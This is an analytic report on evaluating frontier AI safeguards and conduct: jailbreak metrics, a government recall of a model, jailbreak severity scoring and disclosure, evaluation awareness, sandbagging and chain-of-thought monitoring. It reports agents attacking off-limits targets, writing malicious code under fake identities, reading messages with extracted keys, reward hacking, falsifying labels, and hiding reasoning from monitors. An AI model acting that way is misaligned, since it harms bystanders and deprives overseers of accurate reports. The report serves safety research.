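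That change can greatly affect results for borderline answers. If each judge independently has a 60 percent chance of calling an answer harmful, the chance that at least two out of three will do so is 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 + 0.6³, or about 65 percent. The chance that at least four out of five will do so is 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵, or about 34 percent. The same answers could produce nearly twice as many successes under the first rule. The later version applied one panel and one rule to all three models, so its own comparisons are fair, but its rates are not comparable with the earlier ones.

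Testers can avoid some of this by checking what an attack achieved. In an internal test of Fable 5.1, the September successor to Fable 5, Anthropic gave an automated attacker up to 400 calls to the guarded model. Each task had a concrete goal inside a sealed environment, such as encrypting a victim's files, and a program checked whether the attacker had reached it. Anthropic also reran the older models because it had changed some tasks and upgraded a grader since its previous report. Fable 5.1 was about as robust as Fable 5.

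A tester and a developer may disagree about what counts as a break. Trajectory Labs, an outside firm, spent about 74 hours attacking Fable 5.1 and sent more than 6,500 requests. It found no universal jailbreak and got no complete working attack out of Fable 5.1 alone, but it reported 11 candidate breaks. In all 11 cases the testers made progress towards an attack, but Anthropic read the transcripts and concluded that its policy allowed the help they had received. Anthropic may well be right about each case, but it judged them against rules it had written itself.

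### The resilience gap

MLCommons, the consortium behind AILuminate, has tried to make such results comparable by standardizing the attacks and the evaluator. Its *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* introduces version 0.5 of a jailbreak benchmark, which measures how safely a system answers hazardous prompts, first without attacks and then with a standard set of them. The drop in the safety score is called the "resilience gap". The same automated evaluator marks both sets of answers, so that a change of evaluator can't be mistaken for an effect of the attacks.

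Of 39 text models, 35 received a lower safety grade under attack, and the average score fell by 19.81 percentage points. For five systems that also accept images, the average score fell by 25.27 points. Attacks that worked well on one system often did poorly on another, so a defence that suits one developer's model may not suit another's.

The gap can mislead a reader who does not also look at the scores. Suppose one model answers safely 98 percent of the time in ordinary use and 78 percent under attack, while another scores 70 and 65. The first has a gap of 20 points and the second a gap of 5, yet the first is safer in both conditions. Using the same evaluator for both sets of answers removes errors that affect them equally, but not errors that are more common in answers to disguised requests. A fixed set of attacks cannot adapt to a particular model as a person would, so the result is better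 read as the least that an attacker could achieve.

### What the safety margin costs

A filter has to separate harmful requests from harmless ones that look much like them. Someone who asks for help finding a flaw in a program may want to repair it or exploit it. Developers therefore often block some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through. Anthropic calls this a safety margin.

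In an invented example, 100 out of 100,000 requests are harmful. With a narrow margin, the filter blocks 90 of those and 500 harmless requests. With a wide margin, it blocks 99 harmful requests and 4,000 harmless ones. The number of harmful requests that get through falls from ten to one, but the filter blocks about 390 more harmless requests for each additional harmful one it stops. Only about 2 percent of blocked requests are then harmful, even though the filter is working as intended.

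Anthropic gave Fable 5 a much larger safety margin than any of its earlier models. SecurityWeek reported at launch that at most 5 percent of sessions switched to the weaker model. The rate was probably much higher among people who work in security. Katie Moussouris, founder of Luta Security, complained in July of "trigger-happy guardrails" that stop defenders from finding flaws their adversaries will look for anyway.

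The margin also reduces the harm from a jailbreak. Someone who gets slightly past the filter may only get answers to requests that were harmless to begin with, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) places every jailbreak of the model reported by then in this minor category. The design is sensible, but it complicates the evidence, because a tester's report of bypassing the safeguards and the developer's reply that the model produced nothing harmful can both be true.

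Anthropic kept a wide safety margin for Fable 5.1 but updated the filters and expected them to block significantly fewer legitimate requests than Fable 5's filters did at launch.

### From release to recall

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. The US government, UK AISI, private organisations and Anthropic's staff had attacked its safeguards for what the company describes as thousands of hours, and none had found a universal jailbreak. More than 1,000 of those hours came from a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for reporting weaknesses.

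On the same day, Xander Davies, who leads UK AISI's red team, gave a less reassuring account of his team's results. He wrote that the team had made "substantial progress" towards a universal jailbreak, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026). The team needed a few hours to get malicious answers to single questions, and two more days to make the jailbreak sometimes work when the model carried out several steps with tools. His account is compatible with Anthropic's, since he did not claim a complete universal jailbreak. But it suggests that the clean result was partly due to the strongest testers having so little time.

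Researchers at Amazon had meanwhile found a way to make Fable 5 identify several software flaws. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. According to SiliconANGLE, which cites *The Wall Street Journal*, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and other officials about the findings. David Sacks, a co-chair of the president's science and technology council, said the White House had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the model or withdraw it, and that Amodei had declined.

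The order arrived by letter at 5:21 p.m. on June 12. It used export controls to bar every foreign national from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed that the Commerce Department sent the letter. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationalities immediately, so it shut off both models for everyone. CNAS describes the order as the first use of export controls to restrict an AI model.

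In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, issued the same day, Anthropic objected that the letter gave no details and that officials had offered only "verbal evidence" of a narrow jailbreak. Over the next two weeks, the company reviewed Amazon's report with the government and Amazon, and tried the same tasks on other models. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the flaws described in the report. Every model Anthropic tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the single demonstration.

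Anthropic nonetheless trained a new filter, which blocks the technique in the report in over 99 percent of cases. Someone who keeps trying could still get past it, though Anthropic expects that what gets through would be too vague to help an attacker. The new filter also interrupts harmless coding and debugging more often. Researchers at CAISI tested the safeguards before and after the change. Anthropic says they agreed that both versions were "extraordinarily strong", but CAISI itself has not said so publicly.

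The government let a limited group use Mythos 5 again on June 26. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, puts the group at more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable 5 was available again the next day.

### What should justify a recall

The administration said little in public about its evidence, but a reasonable case for acting starts with the capability that the safeguards were blocking. In a test of attacks on the Firefox browser, the model without safeguards produced a working attack in 88.4 percent of trials, compared with 8.8 percent for Opus 4.8. If a jailbreak gave the public access to that added capability, a few days could matter. CNAS reports that the administration attributed the warning to a "highly credible trusted partner", and by Sacks's account the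 developer had refused to act on it. Waiting for an actual attack would have meant acting too late. Anthropic had reasoned in a similar way a year earlier, when it switched on stronger safeguards for Claude Opus 4 without proof that the model needed them.

Anthropic replied that narrow jailbreaks exist for every model on the market, so recalling a product over one would stop nearly all releases. It accepted that a government should be able to block an unsafe model, but wanted a statutory process that is open, fair and based on technical facts. Executive Order 14409, which the president had signed ten days earlier, set up only a voluntary review before release.

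Moussouris, who described herself as apparently the only outside expert to have read the report, sided with Anthropic. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she judged that the researchers had obtained ordinary defensive help and that removing this ability would make the model worse at repairing software. She sits on a Commerce Department technical advisory committee, but Anthropic chose to show her the report. CyberScoop listed her among dozens of security experts who signed an open letter against the controls, and quoted Senator Mark Warner's doubts about whether national security was the real motive.

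On the evidence now public, the finding did not justify withdrawing the model. But Anthropic's comparison shows only that weaker models could do what Amazon's researchers had Fable 5 do, not how well the same technique would have worked on harder tasks. Moussouris says that some of the flaws were already public and that the researchers had planted others. The public ones may have been in the models' training data. A more informative test would apply the technique to tasks that only Mythos 5 can complete. If the government had asked CAISI to run such a test before issuing the order, it might have learned within days whether withdrawing the model was justified.

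The false alarm also did more harm than a delayed launch would have, because people already depended on the model. The British MP Tom Tugendhat complained that dozens of hospitals and companies in his country had lost access overnight. The question of when to step in soon arose again when the government restricted access to OpenAI's GPT-5.6, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*.

Fable 5.1 now lets all users look for flaws in source code, but it still blocks them from looking for flaws in compiled programs, a method attackers use more often. Anthropic therefore decided to permit much of the behaviour that had prompted the recall less than three months earlier.

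### A scale for severity

Anthropic blamed part of the confusion on the lack of an agreed way to describe how bad a jailbreak is. In early July, it published a draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. A scorer rates each jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools can already do the same | The jailbreak produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts |
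| Breadth | It works on a single flaw | It works on many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | It needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | It takes months of specialist work and remains confidential | It is already public |

The scorer adds up the four ratings and converts the total into a level from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is at level 0. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives the example of a publicly shared prompt that switches off safe behaviour across many offensive tasks for level 4, and an example database attack copied from common tutorials for level 0.

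The calculated level is provisional. Reviewers can raise it if, for example, the jailbreak has no quick fix or becomes more dangerous when combined with another open weakness, but they cannot lower it. This stops a developer from lowering an awkward score after calculating it, though the developer can still choose low ratings to begin with.

Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in very widely used software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw that month, when by assumption no other tool could, the capability gain would have been large. A jailbreak that worked only on this flaw would rate zero for breadth, but reviewers could still raise the final level, because the draft lists a new, critical and hard-to-find flaw in common software as one reason to do so. If a jailbroken model found the same flaw today, the capability gain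 would be zero and the jailbreak would be at level 0, because every scanner can now find it.

This makes sense for judging what an attacker gains from one jailbreak. But the baseline rises whenever anyone releases a capable model. If several companies released models that would help with the same serious attack, a jailbreak of any one of them would show no capability gain, although the public would be in more danger. AILuminate's relative grades have a similar weakness.

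The choice of comparison tools can therefore decide the score. The draft refers to widely available tools and models, but it is debatable whether that includes a model that only vetted partners can use, or one that must itself be jailbroken to do the task. With Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 as the baseline, Amazon's finding shows no capability gain and rates level 0. An official who compared it only with ordinary scanning software, or who believed the technique would work on harder targets, could have rated it higher.

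Small disagreements between scorers matter most when the capability gain is near zero. Suppose two scorers rate a jailbreak that is broad, easy to use and already public. One rates its capability gain at 0 and stops, while the other rates it at 1 and adds high ratings on the remaining three axes. This one-point difference on one axis could put their results several levels apart. The draft has no procedure for settling such disagreements, so the developer's own rating would stand unless someone with authority overruled it.

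CNAS proposed four axes of its own in June. Three roughly match Anthropic's, but the fourth, depth, measures whether a jailbreak works for a single question, a longer conversation or an extended task with tools. UK AISI's jailbreak of Fable 5 had progressed along this axis in two days, and Anthropic's scale does not directly measure depth.

Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) reported the plan for a shared standard in July, but no other developer appears to have adopted the scale since. Anthropic cites the four axes in the system card for Fable 5.1, where it says it has found no evidence of a critical jailbreak for that model, Fable 5 or Claude Opus 5. This is a weaker claim than having found no universal jailbreak, because a universal jailbreak that only a specialist could discover might not count as critical.

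### Telling the developer

Developers can score only the jailbreaks they hear about, and researchers often have no good way to report one. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) found that Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceX's AI division exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. They write partly from experience, since Barton-Cooper has reported jailbreaks and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for developers. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI, now SpaceX's AI division, about a universal jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

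Google argues that such weaknesses take long-term work across several disciplines to fix, so a disclosure programme is the wrong tool. Barton-Cooper and Gleave answer that some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Anthropic's new filter for Fable 5, which took about two weeks, gives this claim some support, at least for a single technique. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also suspect that companies fear creating a record that could later help someone sue them.

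OpenAI and Anthropic pay for reports of jailbreaks involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The companies must first accept the researchers, who must also sign a confidentiality agreement that can prevent them from warning another developer whose model has the same weakness. The company then grades the report against criteria the researcher cannot see, and a developer that advertises its safeguards has a reason to give low grades. Because of this incentive, Barton-Cooper and Gleave welcome the severity scale and want independent experts to hear appeals, which is one of several proposals for a permanent referee.

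After the recall, Anthropic opened a separate channel for reporting cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. Anyone can report one without signing a confidentiality agreement, tell other affected companies, and publish the finding once they have agreed on the timing with Anthropic. Anthropic does not pay for these reports, and the channel does not cover biological or chemical weapons.

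## Tests of a model's conduct, and models that recognise tests

Jailbreaks involve a person who wants something harmful, but testers also need to know how a model behaves when nobody asks for harm. For example, it might get round an access restriction to finish an ordinary task. This behaviour is evidence about whether the model is trustworthy. To measure it, testers put the model in a situation where misbehaviour would help it succeed and count how often it misbehaves.

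### Staged temptations

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test that the company built after its agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI took the hardest problems from ExploitGym, a set of capture-the-flag challenges, and planted a second flag in neighbouring infrastructure that the model had no permission to attack. Breaking in there took real effort but was much easier than solving the assigned problem. GPT-5.6 Sol made a substantial attack on the forbidden target in 55.4 percent of runs. Astra never did, and it solved the assigned problem legitimately in 1.3 percent of runs.

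Other staged tests are closer to office work. One checks whether the tested model tries something similar after a second model rejects a command as unsafe. Sol did so in 5 percent of runs and Astra in none. In another, the model meets an "access denied" error or a similar warning. Sol looked for a way round it in 64 percent of runs and Astra in 19 percent.

Ryan Greenblatt, who helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, was not reassured by rates that dropped from high to almost zero. Transformer quotes him as saying that this looks like "whack-a-mole", in which a developer suppresses particular behaviours without removing their cause. OpenAI's results don't settle whether he is right. The company built both office tests after it had finished training Astra, so the improvement extended to situations outside the model's training. But Astra still works around one warning in five, so it has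 not fully learned to respect restrictions.

### Automated auditors

Writing scenarios by hand is slow, so testers increasingly use language models to simulate the tested model's surroundings. One model writes the user's messages and makes up the result of each tool call, and another can grade the transcript. UK AISI used one such tool, Petri, for *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026). The tested model received a difficult hacking challenge on which earlier attempts had failed, and internet access appeared to have been left on by accident.

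In these simulations, Astra wrote malicious code for an outside open-source project and created fake identities to get it accepted. It attacked targets outside the challenge in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. A rate for this behaviour is therefore hard to interpret without the exact instructions.

UK AISI also found that Astra did this more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, but Sol did far worse in OpenAI's planted-flag test, even though both tests measure whether a model will attack something off limits when a hacking task proves too hard. Anyone comparing models on conduct would need several such tests, for the same reason that one refusal benchmark cannot replace another.

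### Counting how often agents cheat

Some testers count misbehaviour in ordinary tasks. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It includes a test of reward hacking, meaning that an agent satisfies the scoring system without properly doing the job. The test covers 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. Faisal (2026) explains in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that an agent cheats if it tampers with the scorer, reaches the goal in a way that undermines it, or crosses a boundary. One agent, asked to free up space in a shared file store, deleted a large file that another team was using and did not report it.

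| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 is 1.2 to 7.8 percent, so the order of the top models is uncertain, but the gap between the top and bottom models is too large to be due to chance. Gray Swan keeps its scenarios private and pays for the public tests itself, though it also sells private tests to AI developers.

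The amount of cheating that testers find depends heavily on how they look for it. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, cites a NIST audit that found cheating in 0.3 percent of logs from Cybench, a hacking benchmark. His team ran 22 models on 23 hacking tasks, each with three prompts, and audited all 1,518 transcripts individually. With the basic prompt, cheating accounted for 37.1 percent of the passes. Prompts that forbade cheating reduced it but did not stop it. The first figure is a share of logs and the second a share of passes, but that difference cannot account for a gap this large. NIST had cautioned that its figures show what its current tool detects and are not absolute claims about any model.

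UK AISI uses a language model to count cheating in transcripts, and likewise treats the counts as lower bounds. It found cheating in all five models it tested. When asked afterwards, the models described their behaviour as wrong in less than half of cases, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. Asking a model about its conduct is therefore a poor substitute for watching it. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) builds loopholes into its tasks and uses a program to detect when an agent exploits them. Its counts are more reliable because they don't depend on a reader's judgement, but they cover only the planted loopholes.

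AI agents can also behave differently in groups. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 preregistered experiments with about 20,000 agents. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually did so after seeing a teammate's cheat, and 94 percent did when the cheat was labelled "accepted". In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. A developer that tests agents one at a time could seriously underestimate how often they will cheat in teams.

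### What happens when the model suspects a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. If a model behaves better when it recognises signs of a test, tests will understate how often it misbehaves in real use.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model misbehaves in 10 percent of the tasks it believes are real and 1 percent of those it suspects are tests. If it suspects a test in a share *a* of runs, it misbehaves in *a* × 1% + (1 − *a*) × 10% of runs overall. Its successor misbehaves at the same two rates but is better at recognising tests.

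| | Runs in which the model suspects a test | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Old model, in testing | 50% | 5.5% |
| New model, in testing | 90% | 1.9% |
| Either model, in ordinary use | 1% | 9.9% |

The developer would see misbehaviour fall by almost two thirds, although nothing had changed for users.

Discarding the runs in which the model mentions a test corrects the rate only if the model always mentions its suspicion. If the new model does so half the time, the developer discards 45 of every 100 runs. Of the 55 that remain, the model silently suspects a test in 45 and takes only 10 to be real. The expected number of bad runs is 45 × 1% + 10 × 10%, or 1.45, which gives a corrected rate of 2.6 percent, still far below the 10 percent rate in runs the model takes to be real.

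Awareness of being tested can also raise the measured rate of harmful behaviour, because a model may be more reckless if it thinks nothing is real. Astra often considered whether UK AISI's scenario was a simulation and sometimes correctly identified inaccuracies in it. If it attacked only when it had good reason to believe the scenario was simulated, the result would be much weaker evidence of danger. But this would be limited reassurance, because models from other developers had wrongly described parts of their environment as simulated and then acted in real systems.

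### How developers measure awareness

The simplest way to check whether a model recognises a test is to have another model read its written reasoning and flag any mention of a test. OpenAI separates general remarks about grading or monitoring from remarks that seem to lead to the good behaviour the test records. Only the second kind directly undermines the result, but the reader has to infer from the text that the remark caused the behaviour and cannot prove it.

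Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, had three days to test Astra before its release. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But at Astra's highest reasoning setting, Apollo found stated awareness of being tested in 50.6 percent of samples. Because of this and the short testing time, Apollo concluded, it seems rightly, that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

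Anthropic also looks for unspoken awareness of being tested. Its June system card for Claude Mythos 5 described awareness of tests and grading as significant and "not always verbalized". For Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviewed each audit transcript, and a judge scored the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the awareness was connected to a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 scored that high in 43 percent of transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models.

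These figures come from *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a critique by the LessWrong contributor cheema (2026). Its main objection is that Anthropic barely estimates how awareness changed the model's behaviour, or even whether it made the behaviour better or worse. The objection is fair, because in the invented example the 90 percent figure would not be a problem if the model behaved identically in both kinds of run. Anthropic asks for this consistency in its constitution for Claude, so the company has good reason to measure it.

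### More realistic tests and altered signals

One remedy is to make tests harder to distinguish from ordinary use. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks that its employees had given to earlier models, removed the final turn from each conversation, and had Astra and Sol each write a new one. Another model simulated the software tools' responses. A monitor then flagged serious misbehaviour, meaning actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. It flagged Astra 34 times and Sol 73 times. In one case, Astra, assigned to investigate duplicate notifications, extracted a secret key from a running service and used it to read messages without asking.

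To check how realistic the simulations were, OpenAI had a model guess which of two transcripts was the original. It picked Astra's simulated transcript 42.6 percent of the time; 50 percent would mean it could not tell the two apart. Astra's reasoning still showed awareness of a test in 9.6 percent of these runs, far less than in Apollo's test but more than Sol's 2.8 percent. Excluding runs in which either model mentioned a test, Astra still had about 57 percent fewer serious flags than Sol.

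This is probably the best evidence in the system card that Astra behaves better than Sol. It has two weaknesses besides unspoken awareness. The tasks came from OpenAI staff, who are unlike most users. The monitor also relied on written reasoning, and Astra writes less of it, so the monitor may have flagged Astra less often partly because it had less evidence.

Another remedy is to suppress, while the model works, its internal signal that it is being tested. Researchers estimate this signal as the difference between the model's internal activity on prompts that look like tests and on prompts that don't. Anthropic suppressed the signal in Claude Mythos Preview. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of the results, the model cooperated more with people trying to misuse it, but deception, power-seeking and self-preservation changed little. Soon afterwards, Anthropic reported that suppressing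 the signal increased deception more in Claude Opus 4.7 than in earlier models.

It is hard to know what else such an intervention removes. In one transcript, a user tried to get Mythos Preview to help with an illegal online market. The output of a tool that puts the model's internal activity into words referred to both a safety test and "escalating user manipulation". If the same internal signal carries suspicion of a test and suspicion of the user, suppressing it could make the model more gullible. The rise in cooperation with misuse would then not show how the model normally treats real users. The method is still useful as a stress test, because good behaviour under the intervention is firmer evidence than good behaviour from an unaltered model.

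### Deliberate underperformance

A model that recognises a test of a dangerous capability might also sandbag (do badly on purpose), and its low score would then be no evidence that it lacks the capability.

Researchers study sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, by training models to hide an ability and then testing whether others can detect it. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (UK AISI, 2025) describes an exercise in which one team prepared five models, some of them sandbagging, and a second team could not reliably identify which ones were. Reading the models' answers failed to expose the sandbagging models because they imitated weaker ones convincingly. Probes of internal activity looked more promising but also gave some wrong results.

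Extra training worked better, and a single correct demonstration of the task was enough to restore the sandbagging models' full performance. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) had found something similar with models that performed well only if the prompt contained a password. Training on a few good demonstrations usually restored their performance without the password. In the UK AISI exercise, training sometimes also improved models that were not sandbagging, so a higher score did not prove that a model had been. This matters less for a release decision, because the developer needs to know what the model can do and can use the higher score in either case.

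Training rules out sandbagging only where the developer has correct demonstrations or can score attempts automatically. For a new kind of weapon, the developer may have neither demonstrations nor automatic scoring. Training that rewards successful attempts also has nothing to reinforce if a model never succeeds, and a model that sandbagged of its own accord might never succeed. The models in both experiments sandbagged only because researchers had taught them to. Transformer quotes OpenAI as admitting that if Astra tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it".

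### Reading the model's reasoning

Most frontier models write out their reasoning, or chain of thought, before they answer. Someone reading it can tell an honest mistake from a deliberate one, even when the resulting action looks the same.

OpenAI tests how informative a model's written reasoning is by having a second model answer questions about what the first one did. For example, it slips a hint into a problem and checks whether the second model can tell from the reasoning that the hint changed the answer. The score is the share of real cases the second model catches multiplied by the share of other cases it correctly clears. Catching 80 percent and clearing 90 percent scores 0.72, while flagging everything scores zero. Astra's reasoning scored lower than Sol's at most lengths, mainly because it was shorter, sometimes empty, and often left out the evidence. On some questions, the hint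 influenced Astra's answers but its reasoning gave an unrelated justification.

*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a December report from UK AISI (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), found that many of the properties that make it possible to oversee models are weakening, some faster than expected. One measure is how hard a problem a model can solve without writing anything down. GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to ifeng's account of the report (2026). The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The report has no figures on how often models leave content out of their reasoning in ordinary use.

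*Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) traces part of this decline to flawed rewards in training, which developers can correct. But avoiding known mistakes may not be enough. OpenAI is fairly confident that its training put no significant direct pressure on what Astra wrote in its reasoning. Astra still became better at controlling that text as it became better at working without writing anything down. OpenAI is investigating the cause. If the trend continues, written reasoning will become less informative as models improve.

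*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) describes five conditions that must all hold for chain-of-thought monitoring to work, the last being that the monitor recognises the harm. If each held independently 90 percent of the time, all five would hold only 59 percent of the time (0.9<sup>5</sup>). The paper proposes an indicator for each condition, so that a developer can report which ones have failed.

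### Looking inside the model

Interpretability research studies a model's internal activity directly instead of relying on what the model writes. Anthropic has trained Claude to translate its own internal activity into readable text, and has found thoughts there that do not appear in the output. Using such methods, Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 was aware that some of its reckless actions were transgressive while it carried them out, which a test that records only actions could not have shown.

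The translation comes from a trained model and can be wrong even when it reads well. Testers should treat it as a lead to check, not as proof of what the model was thinking. Anthropic increasingly applies its methods to real models to make unsafe behaviour and dishonest reasoning easier to detect. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda explains that his team now tests its methods on measurable tasks that stand in for safety problems in today's models. One of the examples that influenced him was Anthropic's work on test awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

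### How much weight to give it

The case for counting evidence from a model's reasoning and internal activity is that nothing else shows whether the model is behaving well only because it suspects a test. Such evidence has also proved useful in practice, since the investigators of the Hugging Face attack relied heavily on the agents' written reasoning to work out what had happened.

The case for giving it little weight is that nobody knows how much these methods miss. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) says the limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood. Outsiders often cannot apply them. Apollo, for example, had no access to GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning and had to compare Astra's awareness with that of an older model. Anthropic had these tools, but after incidents during cybersecurity tests it still raised its estimate of catastrophic misalignment risk from "very low" to "low"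 in September.

Both arguments are sound, but they apply to different findings. Reasoning that describes a plan to deceive is good grounds for delaying a release, because it has few innocent explanations. Reasoning that shows no sign of deception deserves much less weight, and its weight should fall as models become able to do more without writing anything down. It would deserve more weight if developers planted known faults in test models and published how many their methods found.

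OpenAI has promised not to let its ability to monitor models decline further beyond a certain limit unless it has new ways to demonstrate alignment. It has not disclosed the limit, so outsiders cannot tell how close Astra came to it.

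## What statistics and formal proof can establish

Tests of safeguards and conduct often count how many times a model fails. Even a model with no failures in 50 runs might still misbehave once in every 20, and a developer with millions of users has to worry about much rarer failures. Statistics can show which failure rates a test with no failures rules out. A mathematical proof can cover inputs that nobody tried, but only if someone can state exactly what the system must never do.

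### What a clean test rules out

Suppose a model fails on each request with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance of *n* requests without a failure is then (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. A tester who sees no failures can rule out any value of *p* that would have made that result very unlikely, usually meaning a chance below 5 percent. Setting (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. After *n* requests without a failure, the tester can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*.

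| Clean trials | Failure rate ruled out | Failures in a million uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 299 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 1 |

To support a failure rate below 1 percent with 95 percent confidence, a tester needs 299 trials with no failures or 473 trials with one. The tester has to choose the number in advance, because adding trials until the result looks good will overstate the model's safety. Even then, a model can pass by chance. If 20 models each fail exactly 1 percent of the time, about one of them will get through 299 trials without a failure.

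The formula also assumes that the trials are independent. Suppose a tester writes 100 questions and rewords each one 30 times. If the model treats every version of a question alike, the tester effectively has 100 trials, not 3,000, and can rule out only failure rates above 3 percent. The bound also doubles, to 6/*n*, if the grader catches only half of the failures. If the grader wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000, a test of three million answers will produce about 3,000 false alarms that someone has to check.

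### What repeated attempts do to a filter

The same formula applies to repeated attacks. If a filter misses 1 percent of attempts, the chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts gets through is 1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 63 percent. This is why a persistent attacker could still get past Anthropic's new filter for Claude Fable 5.

If a filter misses 1 percent of attacks, an attacker who makes 299 attempts has a 95 percent chance of getting at least one through. A tester needs the same number of trials, all without a miss, to show with 95 percent confidence that the miss rate is below 1 percent. To show that an attacker's chance of success is small, a tester needs many more trials than the attacker has attempts. Keeping that chance below 1 percent over 100 attempts requires a miss rate of about 1 in 10,000, which takes about 30,000 trials without a miss to demonstrate.

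Limiting the number of attempts can take less work than improving the filter. If the developer closes an account after five blocked attempts, the attacker's chance of success per account falls to about 5 percent. With 20 accounts, the attacker's overall chance returns to 63 percent, so the limit works only if the developer can link accounts that belong to the same person.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, tested five small open models on 313 harmful requests, without any jailbreak, to measure the effect of repeated sampling. Llama-3.1-8B's most likely answer was harmful for 1.6 percent of the requests. When they drew 10,000 answers to each request, at least one was harmful for 74 percent of the requests. The share rose from 1 to 27 percent for Phi-4 and from 0.3 to 18 percent for Olmo-3-7B.

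An automated judge marked the answers. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, that alone would produce at least one "harmful" answer for 63 percent of requests. The low figure for Olmo suggests that the judge errs much less often, at least on Olmo's answers. The main finding, that a request a model refuses once may still get a harmful answer after thousands of tries, therefore seems sound.

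### Lessons from aircraft and reactors

Engineers faced the problem of rare failures long before language models, when computers began to control aircraft and nuclear plants. A common requirement for civil aircraft was fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, argued that nobody could know that a program met such a requirement until it had been in use for a very long time.

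If an observer starts with no opinion about a program and then watches it run for *t*<sub>0</sub> hours without failing, the probability that it will run for another *t* hours without failing is *t*<sub>0</sub>/(*t*<sub>0</sub> + *t*). A thousand hours without failure therefore give even odds of another thousand, but only about a 0.1 percent chance of another million. An observer can be confident of a million hours after a thousand-hour test only if they were almost as confident before it.

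In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA calculated how long testers would have to run a highly reliable system before it failed. If the system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, testers running one copy could expect to wait about 1.1 million years for the first failure. With 10,000 copies, they could expect to wait 114 years.

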